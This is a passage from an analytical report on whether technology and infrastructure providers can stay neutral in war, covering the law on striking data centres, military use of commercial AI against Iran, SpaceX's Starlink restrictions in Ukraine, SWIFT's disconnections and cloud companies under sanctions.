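The ICRC is the most prominent supporter of the other view, under which an attacker would have to weigh the loss of any servers it could identify as purely civilian. If it could achieve the same advantage by hacking the military servers or striking only one hall, it would have to do that instead. Whether the civilian data counts as an object is also disputed.

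Both views require the attacker to consider foreseeable physical harm from the loss of a service. If patients would die because a hospital lost its records, their deaths count. People in Dubai had trouble reaching their bank accounts, but that would not count unless it led to something like severe hunger. An attacker may find these effects hard to foresee because operators seldom reveal which services a data centre supports.

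Moffet and Travers would restrict attacks further. They argue that striking a mixed data centre may be indiscriminate because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They rely partly on the Tallinn Manual, which says it is indiscriminate to disable a mostly civilian data centre to reach its military servers when a more focused cyber tool is available. This argument seems weaker against a belligerent without such a tool, though that belligerent would still have to respect proportionality.

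On the American and Israeli view, the whole building is a target even if the army has its own racks, so an operator can protect its civilian customers only by putting the army in a separate building. On the ICRC's view, separate racks or halls could help, but only if the attacker could identify them and had a weapon precise enough to spare the rest of the building. Fires also spread between halls, and in the UAE the water used to put them out caused further damage, so separate buildings are the better choice in practice on either view.

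States must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. Moffet and Travers argue that this requires them to physically separate military data centres from civilian ones, as they would keep a munitions factory out of a residential area. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained modular ones for the Pentagon.

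Not every army can do without the commercial cloud. Israel says that the large companies give it computing and storage that it could not obtain from state-owned data centres. Hickey and colleagues write that many providers cannot yet physically separate military from civilian work, especially when an army buys the same product as other customers. Separation makes the military building easier to identify and attack. A provider that separated the work would protect its civilian customers, but it would still not be neutral.

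### When employees lose protection

A provider's employees are normally civilians, and a belligerent may not target them. They lose that protection "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Working for a company that has a military contract does not by itself remove the protection.

An employee's act must meet all three requirements in the ICRC's guidance. It must be likely to harm a belligerent's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or damage objects that are protected from attack. It must cause that harm directly, either in one causal step or as an integral part of a coordinated military operation. It must also be specifically designed to support one side by harming the other.

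Most work in a data centre does not meet the second requirement. The Tallinn experts agreed that general maintenance of computer equipment is not direct participation, even if an army later uses the equipment in the fighting. They said the same of designing malware and publishing it for anyone to use.

An adversary might read the requirements more broadly. Hickey and colleagues warn that it could claim employees are taking part in hostilities when they design software for military cyber operations or refine AI models that identify targets. It would argue that such work is meant to damage the enemy's forces. On the ICRC's narrower reading, improving a model's general accuracy is too many steps removed from a strike.

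An engineer who sits with an air force unit and corrects the target list for that night's raid is much closer to taking part. The hardest case is probably an engineer at headquarters who updates the model each day of a bombing campaign, using the previous day's strike results. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that work is an "integral part" of the operation.

Employees who are not taking part in hostilities remain civilians even inside a building that is a lawful target, and the attacker must take their likely deaths and injuries into account. The Revolutionary Guards' warning to leave did not change their civilian status. But CSIS doubts that Iran or Russia would respect these distinctions. UNIDIR expects the danger to grow as armies come to depend on civilian engineers to maintain commercial systems near the front.

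### Commercial AI in the war on Iran

The US military used commercial AI before the war and runs some of it on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude, which it used for some intelligence functions. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Claude would remain in military systems for up to six months. According to Kahn, several news organisations then reported that the military used Claude during the strikes on Iran for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations.

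Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Next Web reported in June that Maven was said to run Claude.

There is much less agreement about what the AI contributed to particular strikes. One of them killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision, but also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

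Even a model provider may not know enough to keep its models out of the fighting. The uncertainty also leaves Iran's legal case incomplete. If Claude helped choose targets, the data centre running it was probably a military objective at the time, but no public report identifies that data centre, and it could have been in Virginia.

### What an owner can recover afterwards

An owner whose property served one side may have no right to compensation for a lawful attack. During its war with Spain in 1898, the United States cut submarine telegraph cables, including some that belonged to a company from neutral Britain that operated in Cuba. A British-American tribunal rejected the company's claim in 1923. The decision is available online as *Case of the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company, Limited (Claim No.27)* (2017).

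The tribunal described the business as "a Spanish public service having a military and strategic interest". It held that the United States was "fully justified" in acting against this means of enemy communication. The company's neutral nationality did not outweigh what its cables did for Spain. The tribunal applied practically the same principles in a companion case about another British cable company. That case also dealt with voluntary payments, which a government may make without admitting that it owes them.

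A compute operator whose data centre had hosted a targeting model could expect similar difficulty getting compensation. If the data centre had been purely civilian, the attacking state would be responsible for an unlawful strike, but the owner would still need a court or tribunal with jurisdiction over that state, and assets from which to collect.

The state where the data centre stood may be easier to sue. Hickey and colleagues suggest that an owner look for a contract with that state's government or an investment treaty between that state and the owner's home state. Many such treaties promise "full protection and security", which requires the government to take reasonable care to protect foreign investments. So Amazon could not win just by showing that an Iranian drone got through. National security exceptions could also defeat a claim.

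Home governments could offer more reliable help. CSIS proposes that the United States consider acting as a backup insurer for technology companies if ordinary policies exclude war. It also wants Washington to announce that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. That might deter some attacks, but it would make it harder for the protected companies to persuade America's enemies that they were neutral.

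## What did Starlink do in the war in Ukraine, and who decided?

A belligerent deciding whether to trust a provider will look at how companies behaved in earlier wars. Starlink, the satellite service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has the fullest record, from the war in Ukraine, which is a proxy war for the United States. Starlink carries data between thousands of satellites in low orbit and small dishes called terminals, which soldiers can set up in a trench. It does not run AI models, but SpaceX, like a compute operator, can change an army's service remotely in the middle of an operation.

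### From emergency help to a military contract

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink. Musk replied the same day that the service was active. The speed mattered because the Ukrainian army had relied on modems from another satellite company, Viasat, and a Russian cyberattack had disabled many of them as the invasion began. With Starlink, units could send their commanders live video from reconnaissance drones and correct artillery fire as it landed.

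SpaceX donated some terminals, and the American and Polish governments were among those that paid for others. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep funding the service and asked the Pentagon to pay instead, at a cost of almost $400 million for the next year. After CNN published the request in October, Musk said that SpaceX would go on paying. CNN reported that about 1,300 of the Ukrainian army's terminals still went offline on 24 October because nobody had paid the bill. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine.

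The best-known episode took place in September 2022, when Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives approached the Russian fleet in Crimea and lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first reported that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage during the attack. Isaacson corrected this within days of publication. SpaceX had never activated coverage there, the Ukrainians had wrongly assumed it had, and Musk refused their urgent request to turn it on. The uncorrected version still circulates, for example in The Insider's *No connection*.

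Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions on Crimea barred the company from providing service there without government permission, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn it on. The correction makes his decision look much less like sabotage, because he declined to extend a service rather than cutting one off, though the sea drones lost their connection either way.

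The reported shutdown around Kherson would be more serious. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage there during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. Its sources said he feared that Russia would respond to a large Ukrainian success with nuclear weapons. They said troops lost contact with one another and drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian official said that an attempt to encircle Russian forces stalled as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors. If the sources are right, Musk disconnected soldiers who were already using the service, and neither Ukraine nor the US government had asked him to. Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson that November.

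In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink. She accepted that troops would use it to communicate but said SpaceX had never intended it for offensive purposes. She did not describe the steps, and Ukrainian forces continued to put terminals on drones, so the effect at the front is unclear.

By then SpaceX had created Starshield, a separate service for governments that uses Starlink's satellites with stronger encryption. The Pentagon is its biggest customer. Ukraine's access became public in December 2024, and the current contract reportedly runs until April 2027 with German funding, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Ukraine's army therefore depends on a service that Germany pays for, the US military administers and SpaceX operates.

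Ukraine soon had reason to worry about this arrangement. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off from Starlink if it did not sign an agreement on its minerals. Musk called the report false. In March he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but that he would never do so, and no cutoff followed.

### The whitelist of February 2026

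Russia smuggled in Starlink terminals through third countries and activated the accounts in other people's names. By the end of 2023, its army was using them to communicate between fixed positions, as Khimich recounts in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (2026). In December 2025 it began using them to guide drones on a large scale. A satellite link is harder to jam than an ordinary radio link, and it lets an operator steer a drone by live video at much greater range.

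Videos from Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, showed strikes 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front. The unit used drones against moving vehicles on the Pokrovsk–Dnipro highway, Ukraine's main supply route in the western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). On 26 January a drone controlled through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours. The next day another reportedly hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people, only one of them a serviceman.

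Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly urged Musk to act. Ukraine's government then arranged two measures with SpaceX. By 31 January, terminals in Ukraine were losing their connection when they moved faster than about 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones on which Russia had mounted them. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* gives the limit as 75 to 90 km/h. Ukrainian units with Starshield accounts could stay connected at higher speeds, but only a few thousand of the roughly 200,000 terminals in Ukraine had such accounts.

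Fedorov, by then defence minister, announced the second measure on 2 February. A terminal anywhere in Ukraine, including the occupied areas, would work only if its identifying number was on a whitelist. Ukraine compiles the list and SpaceX enforces it across the network. Soldiers register their terminals through the army's battlefield software, while civilians go to a post office or public service centre. At first Ukraine updated the list once a day, and some of its own units lost service because they had not registered in time. Russian troops reported mass failures on 5 February.

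Ukrainian officials described the result as a catastrophe for Russia. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said Russian units had "lost all control" and assaults had stopped in many places (bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026)). A pro-Ukrainian partisan group said Russian soldiers without communications had killed twelve of their own men, which TWZ could not verify.

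The Ukrainian General Staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually high, and the number would probably have fallen even if the terminals had kept working.

Evidence from the Russian side is mixed too. A deputy defence minister said the loss of Starlink had not affected drone operations. Pro-war bloggers, who had less reason to help Ukraine's case, reported that command posts had no video and that control of the troops had fallen back to its 2022 level. Soldiers returned to radios and field telephones. They also tried Gazprom's Yamal satellites, but the satellites' high orbit delays the signal, and the large dishes they require can reveal a command post's position.

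Estimates of the ground Ukraine retook in the following days range from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres. The higher figure was calculated from maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. NATO officials and independent analysts linked the gains to the shutdown. The Insider notes that Ukraine had also moved large forces into the area, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

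The measures had their clearest effect on the long-range drones Ukraine was targeting. In the first weeks afterwards, Rubikon published no new videos of strikes deep behind the front, and Ukrainian troops noticed that one type of drone had disappeared from the Dnipropetrovsk region. The missing videos do not prove that the strikes stopped, but this evidence is better than the count of assaults.

Russia soon looked for ways to get onto the list. It paid Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names and, according to Ukrainian officials, blackmailed the families of prisoners of war into doing so. A group of Ukrainian hackers set up a fake registration service, collected almost $6,000 from Russian customers and obtained the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals. Khimich reports that one Russian agent registered over 1,000 terminals. He argues that a service sold to the public cannot reliably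 keep armies out, so a government must either restrict civilians or accept some military abuse. A model provider that tried to refuse one army would have the same problem with accounts opened in other people's names.

The whitelist was not an impartial rule, because it let Ukraine, one of the belligerents, decide who could use the service. A ban on every terminal aboard a weapon would have covered both armies. SpaceX can fairly answer that Ukraine is the lawful government of the territory and that Russia was never a customer, which might justify the decision but does not make it neutral.

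### The speed limits of October and November 2026

On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian troops reported that Starshield had begun to fail on fast-moving drones. SpaceX had given them no warning, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). At first, connections dropped at speeds ranging from about 60 to 160 km/h, but the limit later settled at 160 km/h.

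The limit affected defence as well as attack. Ukraine uses Starshield on its interceptor drones against Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones, which the interceptors could not catch at 160 km/h. Two senators later wrote that Russia had launched nearly 4,000 strikes during the disruption (YAC News' *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records* (2026)). That figure indicates how much Ukraine needed the interceptors, but it does not measure how many strikes got through because of the limit. Ukraine's defence ministry said full speed returned on 24 October (Ravid 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*).

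It is still unclear who gave the order. Two US officials and a Western official said it came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders received a message that the service needed to be slowed (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026)). A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was a matter for SpaceX and Musk. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave the order but disagreed about the circumstances.

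Musk's explanation changed in emphasis. On 15 October he said the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits are up to the military or the president. Ten days into the dispute he wrote that Ukraine had broken the rules of ordinary Starlink by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" (Silverman 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). Both statements could be true because they concern different services, but the second does not explain why Starshield slowed down.

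Beskrestnov, now advising President Volodymyr Zelensky, replied that ordinary terminals already cut out at 70 to 90 km/h and did not work in Russia, so Ukraine could not have used them for longer-range strikes (ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026)). Earlier that month, a source in the Ukrainian armed forces had put that cutoff at 160 km/h, so Ukraine's account isn't entirely consistent either.

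Washington had a plausible motive, because it was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, which President Trump blamed for high fuel prices, and had reportedly threatened to withhold intelligence and weapons. However, Kirill Lyukov, who runs drone projects at a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that the limits could not have affected those attacks, because Ukraine has no Starlink service over Russia. The limits would make sense only as leverage. Lyukov also thought a software fault was possible.

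Nine senators from both parties sent the Pentagon's inspector general a letter requesting an investigation, noting that the US Space Force administers at least part of the contract (Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators* (2026)). The inspector general declined, calling the issue a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force (ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026)).

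On 12 November Zelensky said the Starshield speed limit had returned along the entire front (Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026)). SpaceX told TWZ that this was false and that nothing had changed. A Ukrainian unit had told Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, about the same limit, saying its strike drones had to fly slower and were easier to shoot down (Altman 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). Lee thought it was too early to judge the effect on the fighting. Two Democratic senators then told Musk to preserve SpaceX's records and to confirm by 30 November that he had.

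This confusion makes any provider's promise harder to trust. A commander whose drones lose their connection cannot tell whether the cause is a fault, a company rule or a government order, and so doesn't know whose assurances to rely on next time.

### Why every setting favours somebody

SpaceX can restrict Starlink service by area, terminal and speed. In Ukraine, each of these settings helped one army whether SpaceX changed it or not, so the company could not have stayed neutral by choosing the settings before the war and never changing them.

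| Setting | If SpaceX leaves it alone | If SpaceX changes it |
|---|---|---|
| No service off Crimea | Russia's fleet is safer from sea drones | Ukraine can steer sea drones to the harbour |
| No service in Russia | Ukrainian drones lose the link at the border | Ukraine can guide strikes deep inside Russia |
| Any terminal works in Ukraine | Russian units can use smuggled terminals | Ukraine decides who has service |
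| No speed limit on ordinary terminals | Both armies can guide fast drones | Only units with special accounts can |
| No speed limit on Starshield | Ukraine can intercept jet-powered drones | More Russian drones get through |

Before February 2026, Starlink's coverage gave Russia an advantage because it included Ukraine but not Russia. A smuggled terminal could guide a Russian drone to a Ukrainian city, but a Ukrainian drone lost its connection when it crossed the border. SpaceX presumably did not intend this, since sanctions and the lack of a Russian licence are enough to explain the coverage. Zelensky said that the defence ministry had sought Trump's approval, and more than $1 billion in funding, to use Starlink for defence on Russian territory (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*).

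A uniform rule would not have solved the problem either. The same speed limit on every terminal would hurt whichever army relied more on fast drones, and an army can change its tactics faster than a company can revise its policy. AI providers can similarly restrict access by country or account and limit computing time. If an attacker had built its planning around a model and the defender had not, a provider that changed nothing would help the attacker.

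### What explains SpaceX's decisions?

Money explains the 2022 request to the Pentagon and the terminals that lost service over an unpaid bill, but little else. SpaceX gave away part of the early service, Musk publicly backed down over the funding, and the whitelist disconnected paying customers.

Fear of escalation could explain the refusal off Crimea, the reported order at Kherson and Shotwell's limits on drones. Musk gave it as his reason for the Crimea refusal. But the same fear would have been a reason to avoid the whitelist, which disrupted a nuclear-armed army's communications during a battle. It also cannot explain the October limit, which slowed interceptors over Ukraine's own territory. Musk may have stopped worrying about nuclear war by 2026, but that is hard to test.

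Musk's politics are harder to separate from that fear. In October 2022 he proposed a peace plan under which Crimea would be formally Russian, and he later criticised Zelensky repeatedly. Either those views or a fear of nuclear war would explain why he refused the request for coverage off Crimea. But if hostility to Ukraine were the main cause, early 2025 would have been the obvious time to cut the service, because Musk was then working for a US president who was openly quarrelling with Zelensky. He kept it running, and a year later he helped to disconnect the Russians.

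Government contracts matter much more after June 2023 than before. They could explain the October limit if the officials who blamed the White House are right, and Musk's claim that Washington controls Starshield supports that explanation. They cannot explain the decisions of 2022, when SpaceX had no such contract for Ukraine, although sanctions law may have contributed to the refusal to provide service off Crimea.

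The most likely explanation is that the decision-makers changed. In 2022 Musk made the important choices himself, and fear of escalation was probably his main reason. As the US government became the paying customer, it gained more say over what Ukraine's army could do with the service. The evidence for the government's growing influence is incomplete, and SpaceX's records could disprove it. Neither period is encouraging for someone hoping to rely on a neutral provider, because one man's judgement is unpredictable and a government takes sides.

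SpaceX's written rules did little to constrain either. Musk said in October that ordinary Starlink is for "civilian or defensive use", but under the terms on its website, the product isn't meant for "offensive or defensive weaponry". Musk's description would therefore allow an interceptor drone that the terms would forbid.

### Threats against the satellites

Russia gave its clearest official warning at the United Nations in October 2022, when Konstantin Vorontsov, a foreign ministry official, said that "quasi-civilian" satellites used in the war could become a legitimate target for retaliation. After the whitelist took effect, the Russian television host Vladimir Solovyov suggested striking Starlink's satellites or the factories that make its terminals. He often makes such threats and does not speak for the government.

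Chinese warnings about Starlink have come mainly from researchers and the military press. In May 2022, the military's newspaper, PLA Daily, warned that Starlink was serving American military power. In April 2022, Chinese engineers with ties to the military published a paper calling for ways to disable the satellites if they threatened national security. The paper suggests that Chinese planners would treat Starlink as part of the American side in a war over Taiwan, although it was a research proposal and China was not a party to the war in Ukraine.

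A satellite that relays video to an attacking drone could well be a military objective. But destroying one would bring little military advantage because other satellites would take over its traffic, and the debris could damage the attacker's own satellites. A strike would also risk a direct confrontation with the United States, which is responsible under space law for what its companies do in orbit. Russia has not publicly attacked any Starlink satellite and has tried to jam the signal instead.

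Russia is also building a replacement for Starlink, called Rassvet. Katola reports in *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (2026) that Ukraine has identified 49 Russian and Belarusian firms working on the network, and that 23 of them face no sanctions from Ukraine's allies. Ukraine is developing its own satellite system, even though SpaceX helped it in the war. Ukrainian officials admit the system will not come close to replacing Starlink.

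## What happened to SWIFT and the cloud companies when sanctions came?

Thousands of banks jointly own SWIFT, the network they use to send each other payment instructions, so nobody can decide alone what it does, as Musk could with Starlink off Crimea. SWIFT calls itself neutral, and governments have tested that claim at least four times since 2001. The tests came in peacetime or during wars in which Belgium, SWIFT's home state, was not fighting a great power.

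### A network that holds no money

When a bank in Brazil pays a bank in Japan, SWIFT carries the instruction, confirms who sent it and keeps a record. The money moves through accounts that banks hold with one another. A bank that loses access to SWIFT therefore keeps its money, but it can no longer easily send payment instructions to foreign banks.

European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a rival system from the New York bank that became Citibank. The founders put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London as financial centres (Farrell and Newman 2019, *Weaponised interdependence*), and they were not thinking about war.

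SWIFT now connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. About 2,400 shareholders elect its 25 directors. The European Central Bank and the central banks of eleven rich countries oversee it, and a wider forum set up in 2012 also included the central banks of Russia and China. SWIFT describes itself as a "neutral utility" that does not monitor its users' messages and has no authority to decide on sanctions. But it is a Belgian company, so it must obey EU law.

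In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, SWIFT faced pressure to disconnect Russian banks, and pro-Palestinian groups wanted it to disconnect Israeli ones. It refused both demands, saying that it would not act alone "as a result of political pressure" (PYMNTS's *SWIFT Says It “Has No Authority” To Unplug Russia Or Israel*). Its neutrality thus amounts to serving every eligible bank unless the law forbids it, a limited commitment that SWIFT has not always kept.

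### Secret access to the records

Governments wanted SWIFT's records before they wanted it to disconnect anyone. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access to them. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks.

That defence failed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US Treasury concluded that it could subpoena SWIFT, which kept a full copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. SWIFT complied in secret, and the Treasury used the data to trace terrorist financing. The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006.

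SWIFT later rearranged its data centres so that messages within Europe stayed on European servers. Washington then had to negotiate with the EU for access, and an agreement took effect in August 2010. The move gave Europe a say in the surveillance programme but did not end it. According to Farrell and Newman, the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of it as long as the United States shared what it found. In 2017 the European Commission called the programme an important and efficient tool against terrorism.

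American law determined the outcome here. No bank lost service, and SWIFT could say it had treated its members alike, but only some governments could see the results. An AI provider could have the same problem with more revealing records. A payment message names the parties and the amount, whereas a military officer's questions to a model might describe an operation before it begins. An enemy state might fear exposing those questions more than losing the service.

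### The disconnections

The dates below come from SWIFT's own statements, and the numbers for Russia and Belarus from SWIFT and the EU.

| Date | Banks disconnected | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Iranian banks under EU sanctions | EU Regulation 267/2012 |
| November 2018 | "Certain Iranian banks" | No EU order |
| 12 March 2022 | Seven Russian | EU Regulation 2022/345 |
| 20 March 2022 | Three Belarusian | EU Regulation 2022/398 |
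| 14 June 2022 | Three more Russian, one more Belarusian | EU Regulations 2022/879 and 2022/877 |
| March and July 2025 | 13 and then 22 more Russian | EU Regulation 833/2014, as amended |

SWIFT's first disconnection, of Iranian banks, began with a campaign in the United States. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a pressure group led by former diplomats, wrote to SWIFT accusing it of helping Iran to finance its nuclear programme. On 2 February the US Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have allowed the government to sanction SWIFT. The EU, which had its own worries about the programme, banned SWIFT in March from serving Iranian banks on its sanctions list.

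SWIFT's chief executive, Lazaro Campos, called disconnecting banks "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other institutions used the network in 2010, and press reports put the number expelled at up to 30. Iran made reconnection a priority in the negotiations over its nuclear programme, and many of the banks returned in January 2016 after the EU took them off its sanctions list.

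In 2018 SWIFT had no such order to obey. President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement in May and reimposed American sanctions, but the EU still supported the agreement and had extended its "blocking statute", which forbids European companies from complying with those sanctions. The US Treasury warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it kept serving the Iranian banks that Washington had listed, and in November SWIFT suspended some of them.

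SWIFT calls the 2018 disconnection an "isolated event" and says it acted to protect the stability of the global financial system. Farrell and Newman attribute it to the American threat to sanction SWIFT. Both explanations could be true, because sanctions on SWIFT might have disrupted payments everywhere. SWIFT also had a reason not to mention the threat, since admitting that it was obeying Washington could have put it in breach of EU law. Its published list of disconnections made "for sanctions purposes" includes 2012, 2022 and 2025 but omits 2018.

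This is the most damaging of the four tests. A bank that knows SWIFT obeys EU law can at least follow what the EU is planning. But the Iranian banks lost their service because SWIFT feared a foreign government, even though the law of its home state favored keeping them connected.

Removing Russian banks from SWIFT in 2022 was legally simple by comparison. The EU ordered it after consulting the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States, and SWIFT complied. SWIFT (2022) described itself as a "politically neutral cooperative" in the statement announcing the disconnection.

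The EU chose which Russian banks to disconnect from SWIFT with its own interests in mind. It spared Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, until June 2022, and left Gazprombank connected throughout that year because European customers used it to pay for Russian gas. SWIFT had no influence over these choices, and a Russian bank could not have gained an exemption by trusting SWIFT's neutrality.

### How a shared network becomes a weapon

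Farrell and Newman use SWIFT to explain what they call "weaponized interdependence". Businesses build a shared network because it saves them money, and new members join the one that most others already use. Eventually most traffic passes through a few hubs. Leaving becomes hard, because a bank that moves to another network has to persuade its partners to move too.

A government with power over a network hub can watch the traffic passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also use the hub as a chokepoint by cutting off others who depend on it. It can do either even if nobody built the network for that purpose and its owners don't want to take a side.

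To exploit a hub, a government needs control of it and also laws and agencies that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and the EU could use SWIFT as a chokepoint most effectively when they agreed, since SWIFT was exposed to both. The events of 2018 suggest that the United States can sometimes do so without the EU's consent. SWIFT's member banks need dollars and American customers, so a threat from the US Treasury can outweigh a contrary EU rule.

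Other scholars expect interdependence to restrain governments. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye thought that global networks would have several hubs and that their imbalances would shrink over time. Nye also argued that states with entangled economies are less likely to attack one another because an attack would also damage the attacker. The exemption for Gazprombank supports Nye up to a point, but it lasted because Europe needed gas.

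The theory fits AI imperfectly because a hospital can use a different company's model from the ones its suppliers use, whereas a bank needs the same network as its partners. A customer that loses one AI provider could therefore switch to another with spare capacity, but that helps only if the same government cannot order the second provider to refuse too. Because so much of the world's advanced computing power is under American or Chinese control, most of a customer's alternatives might be subject to the same government.

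### What Russia and China built instead

Russia's central bank began building its own messaging network, SPFS, in 2014, when Western politicians were first discussing a SWIFT ban. SPFS carries most of the traffic between Russian banks but has spread slowly abroad. At the start of 2024 it had about 160 foreign users in 20 countries.

Western governments have made it risky to join SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT. In June 2024 the EU barred European companies operating outside Russia from connecting to it, and that November the US Treasury warned foreign banks that joining could expose them to sanctions. A replacement network outside a foreign government's control can still be of limited use if that government can punish those who connect to it.

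China's system, CIPS, opened in 2015 and both carries messages and settles payments in yuan. In 2024 it handled about 8.2 million payments worth 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion), up more than 40% in value from the year before. SWIFT carried over 6.5 billion messages in 2016. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one payment can require several messages, but SWIFT's traffic is far larger.

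CIPS also depends partly on SWIFT, because many foreign banks still use SWIFT to send it instructions. It could still let China keep some trade going if the EU disconnected Chinese banks from SWIFT, since China would only need an alternative to SWIFT for trade with its essential partners.

### Ukraine's records and Russia's customers

Cloud companies had more freedom to choose than SWIFT did when Russia invaded Ukraine. Ukrainian law had restricted storing state data abroad, but parliament relaxed it on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion. On the day the war began, Amazon staff met Ukraine's ambassador in London to decide which records to save first. These included the population, property and tax registers.

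Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices into Ukraine, copied data onto them and uploaded it to data centres elsewhere. By the end of 2022 it had moved more than ten petabytes, or ten million gigabytes. Microsoft also moved government data and promised Ukraine technology aid worth more than $400 million in total. Microsoft reported that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a government data centre.

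Ukraine changed its law to allow the transfer, and the companies chose to help without any government ordering them to. Microsoft could reconcile the work with its 2017 promise to protect customers everywhere, since it was defending records from attack. But to be impartial, it would have had to offer Russian ministries the same protection, and it was already reducing its business in Russia.

Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia on 4 March 2022. Four days later, Amazon stopped accepting new cloud customers from Russia and Belarus. Amazon had little to give up because it had no data centres or offices in Russia and said it had a long-standing policy of not doing business with the Russian government. Sanctions and export controls already prohibited some sales, but both companies went further than those rules required.

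Many existing Russian customers kept their service for another two years. In December 2023, EU Regulation 2023/2878 banned the supply of business management and industrial design software to the Russian government and companies established in Russia, with a transition period until 20 March 2024. Microsoft told Russian corporate customers that it would suspend the affected cloud products around that date. A similar US ban on cloud services for such software took effect in September 2024.

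The companies chose to stop most new business, and the law later required them to withdraw services that customers had built into their work. The withdrawal does more damage to a customer. It also came long after the fighting began, so a Russian firm that was still online in 2023 would have been wrong to conclude that its provider had decided to stay neutral.

### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The court had sought to prosecute Israeli leaders over the war in Gaza and also had an investigation concerning Afghanistan. American companies could no longer provide Khan with financial, material or technological services. Violators risked fines and up to twenty years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

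In May the Associated Press, relying on court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Microsoft had not answered the AP's request for comment.

Microsoft does not dispute that Khan lost the account. Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had at no point ceased or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated that denial to journalists in June, as heise online reported in *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. In neither statement did the company say who disconnected Khan.

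Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, later told a British parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision, "not Microsoft". The company then asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. It is therefore still unclear who closed the account, but this matters less because, even if a court employee did it, the reason was an American order that threatened the court's supplier.

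Sanctions law was the main cause here, and fear of breaking it made the effects wider. By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court. Lawyers could not say exactly what counted as "material support", and some staff reportedly lost access to whole case files while colleagues worked out the risks. The Dutch government, as the court's host, began talking to the court's suppliers to stop them from doing more than the sanctions required.

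The court kept working and kept using Microsoft, but in October 2025 it confirmed it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company. Reuters had reported in September 2025 that the US government was considering sanctions on the court as a whole. Those would be much worse, since the court depends on digital services to pay staff and run its security as well as to send email.

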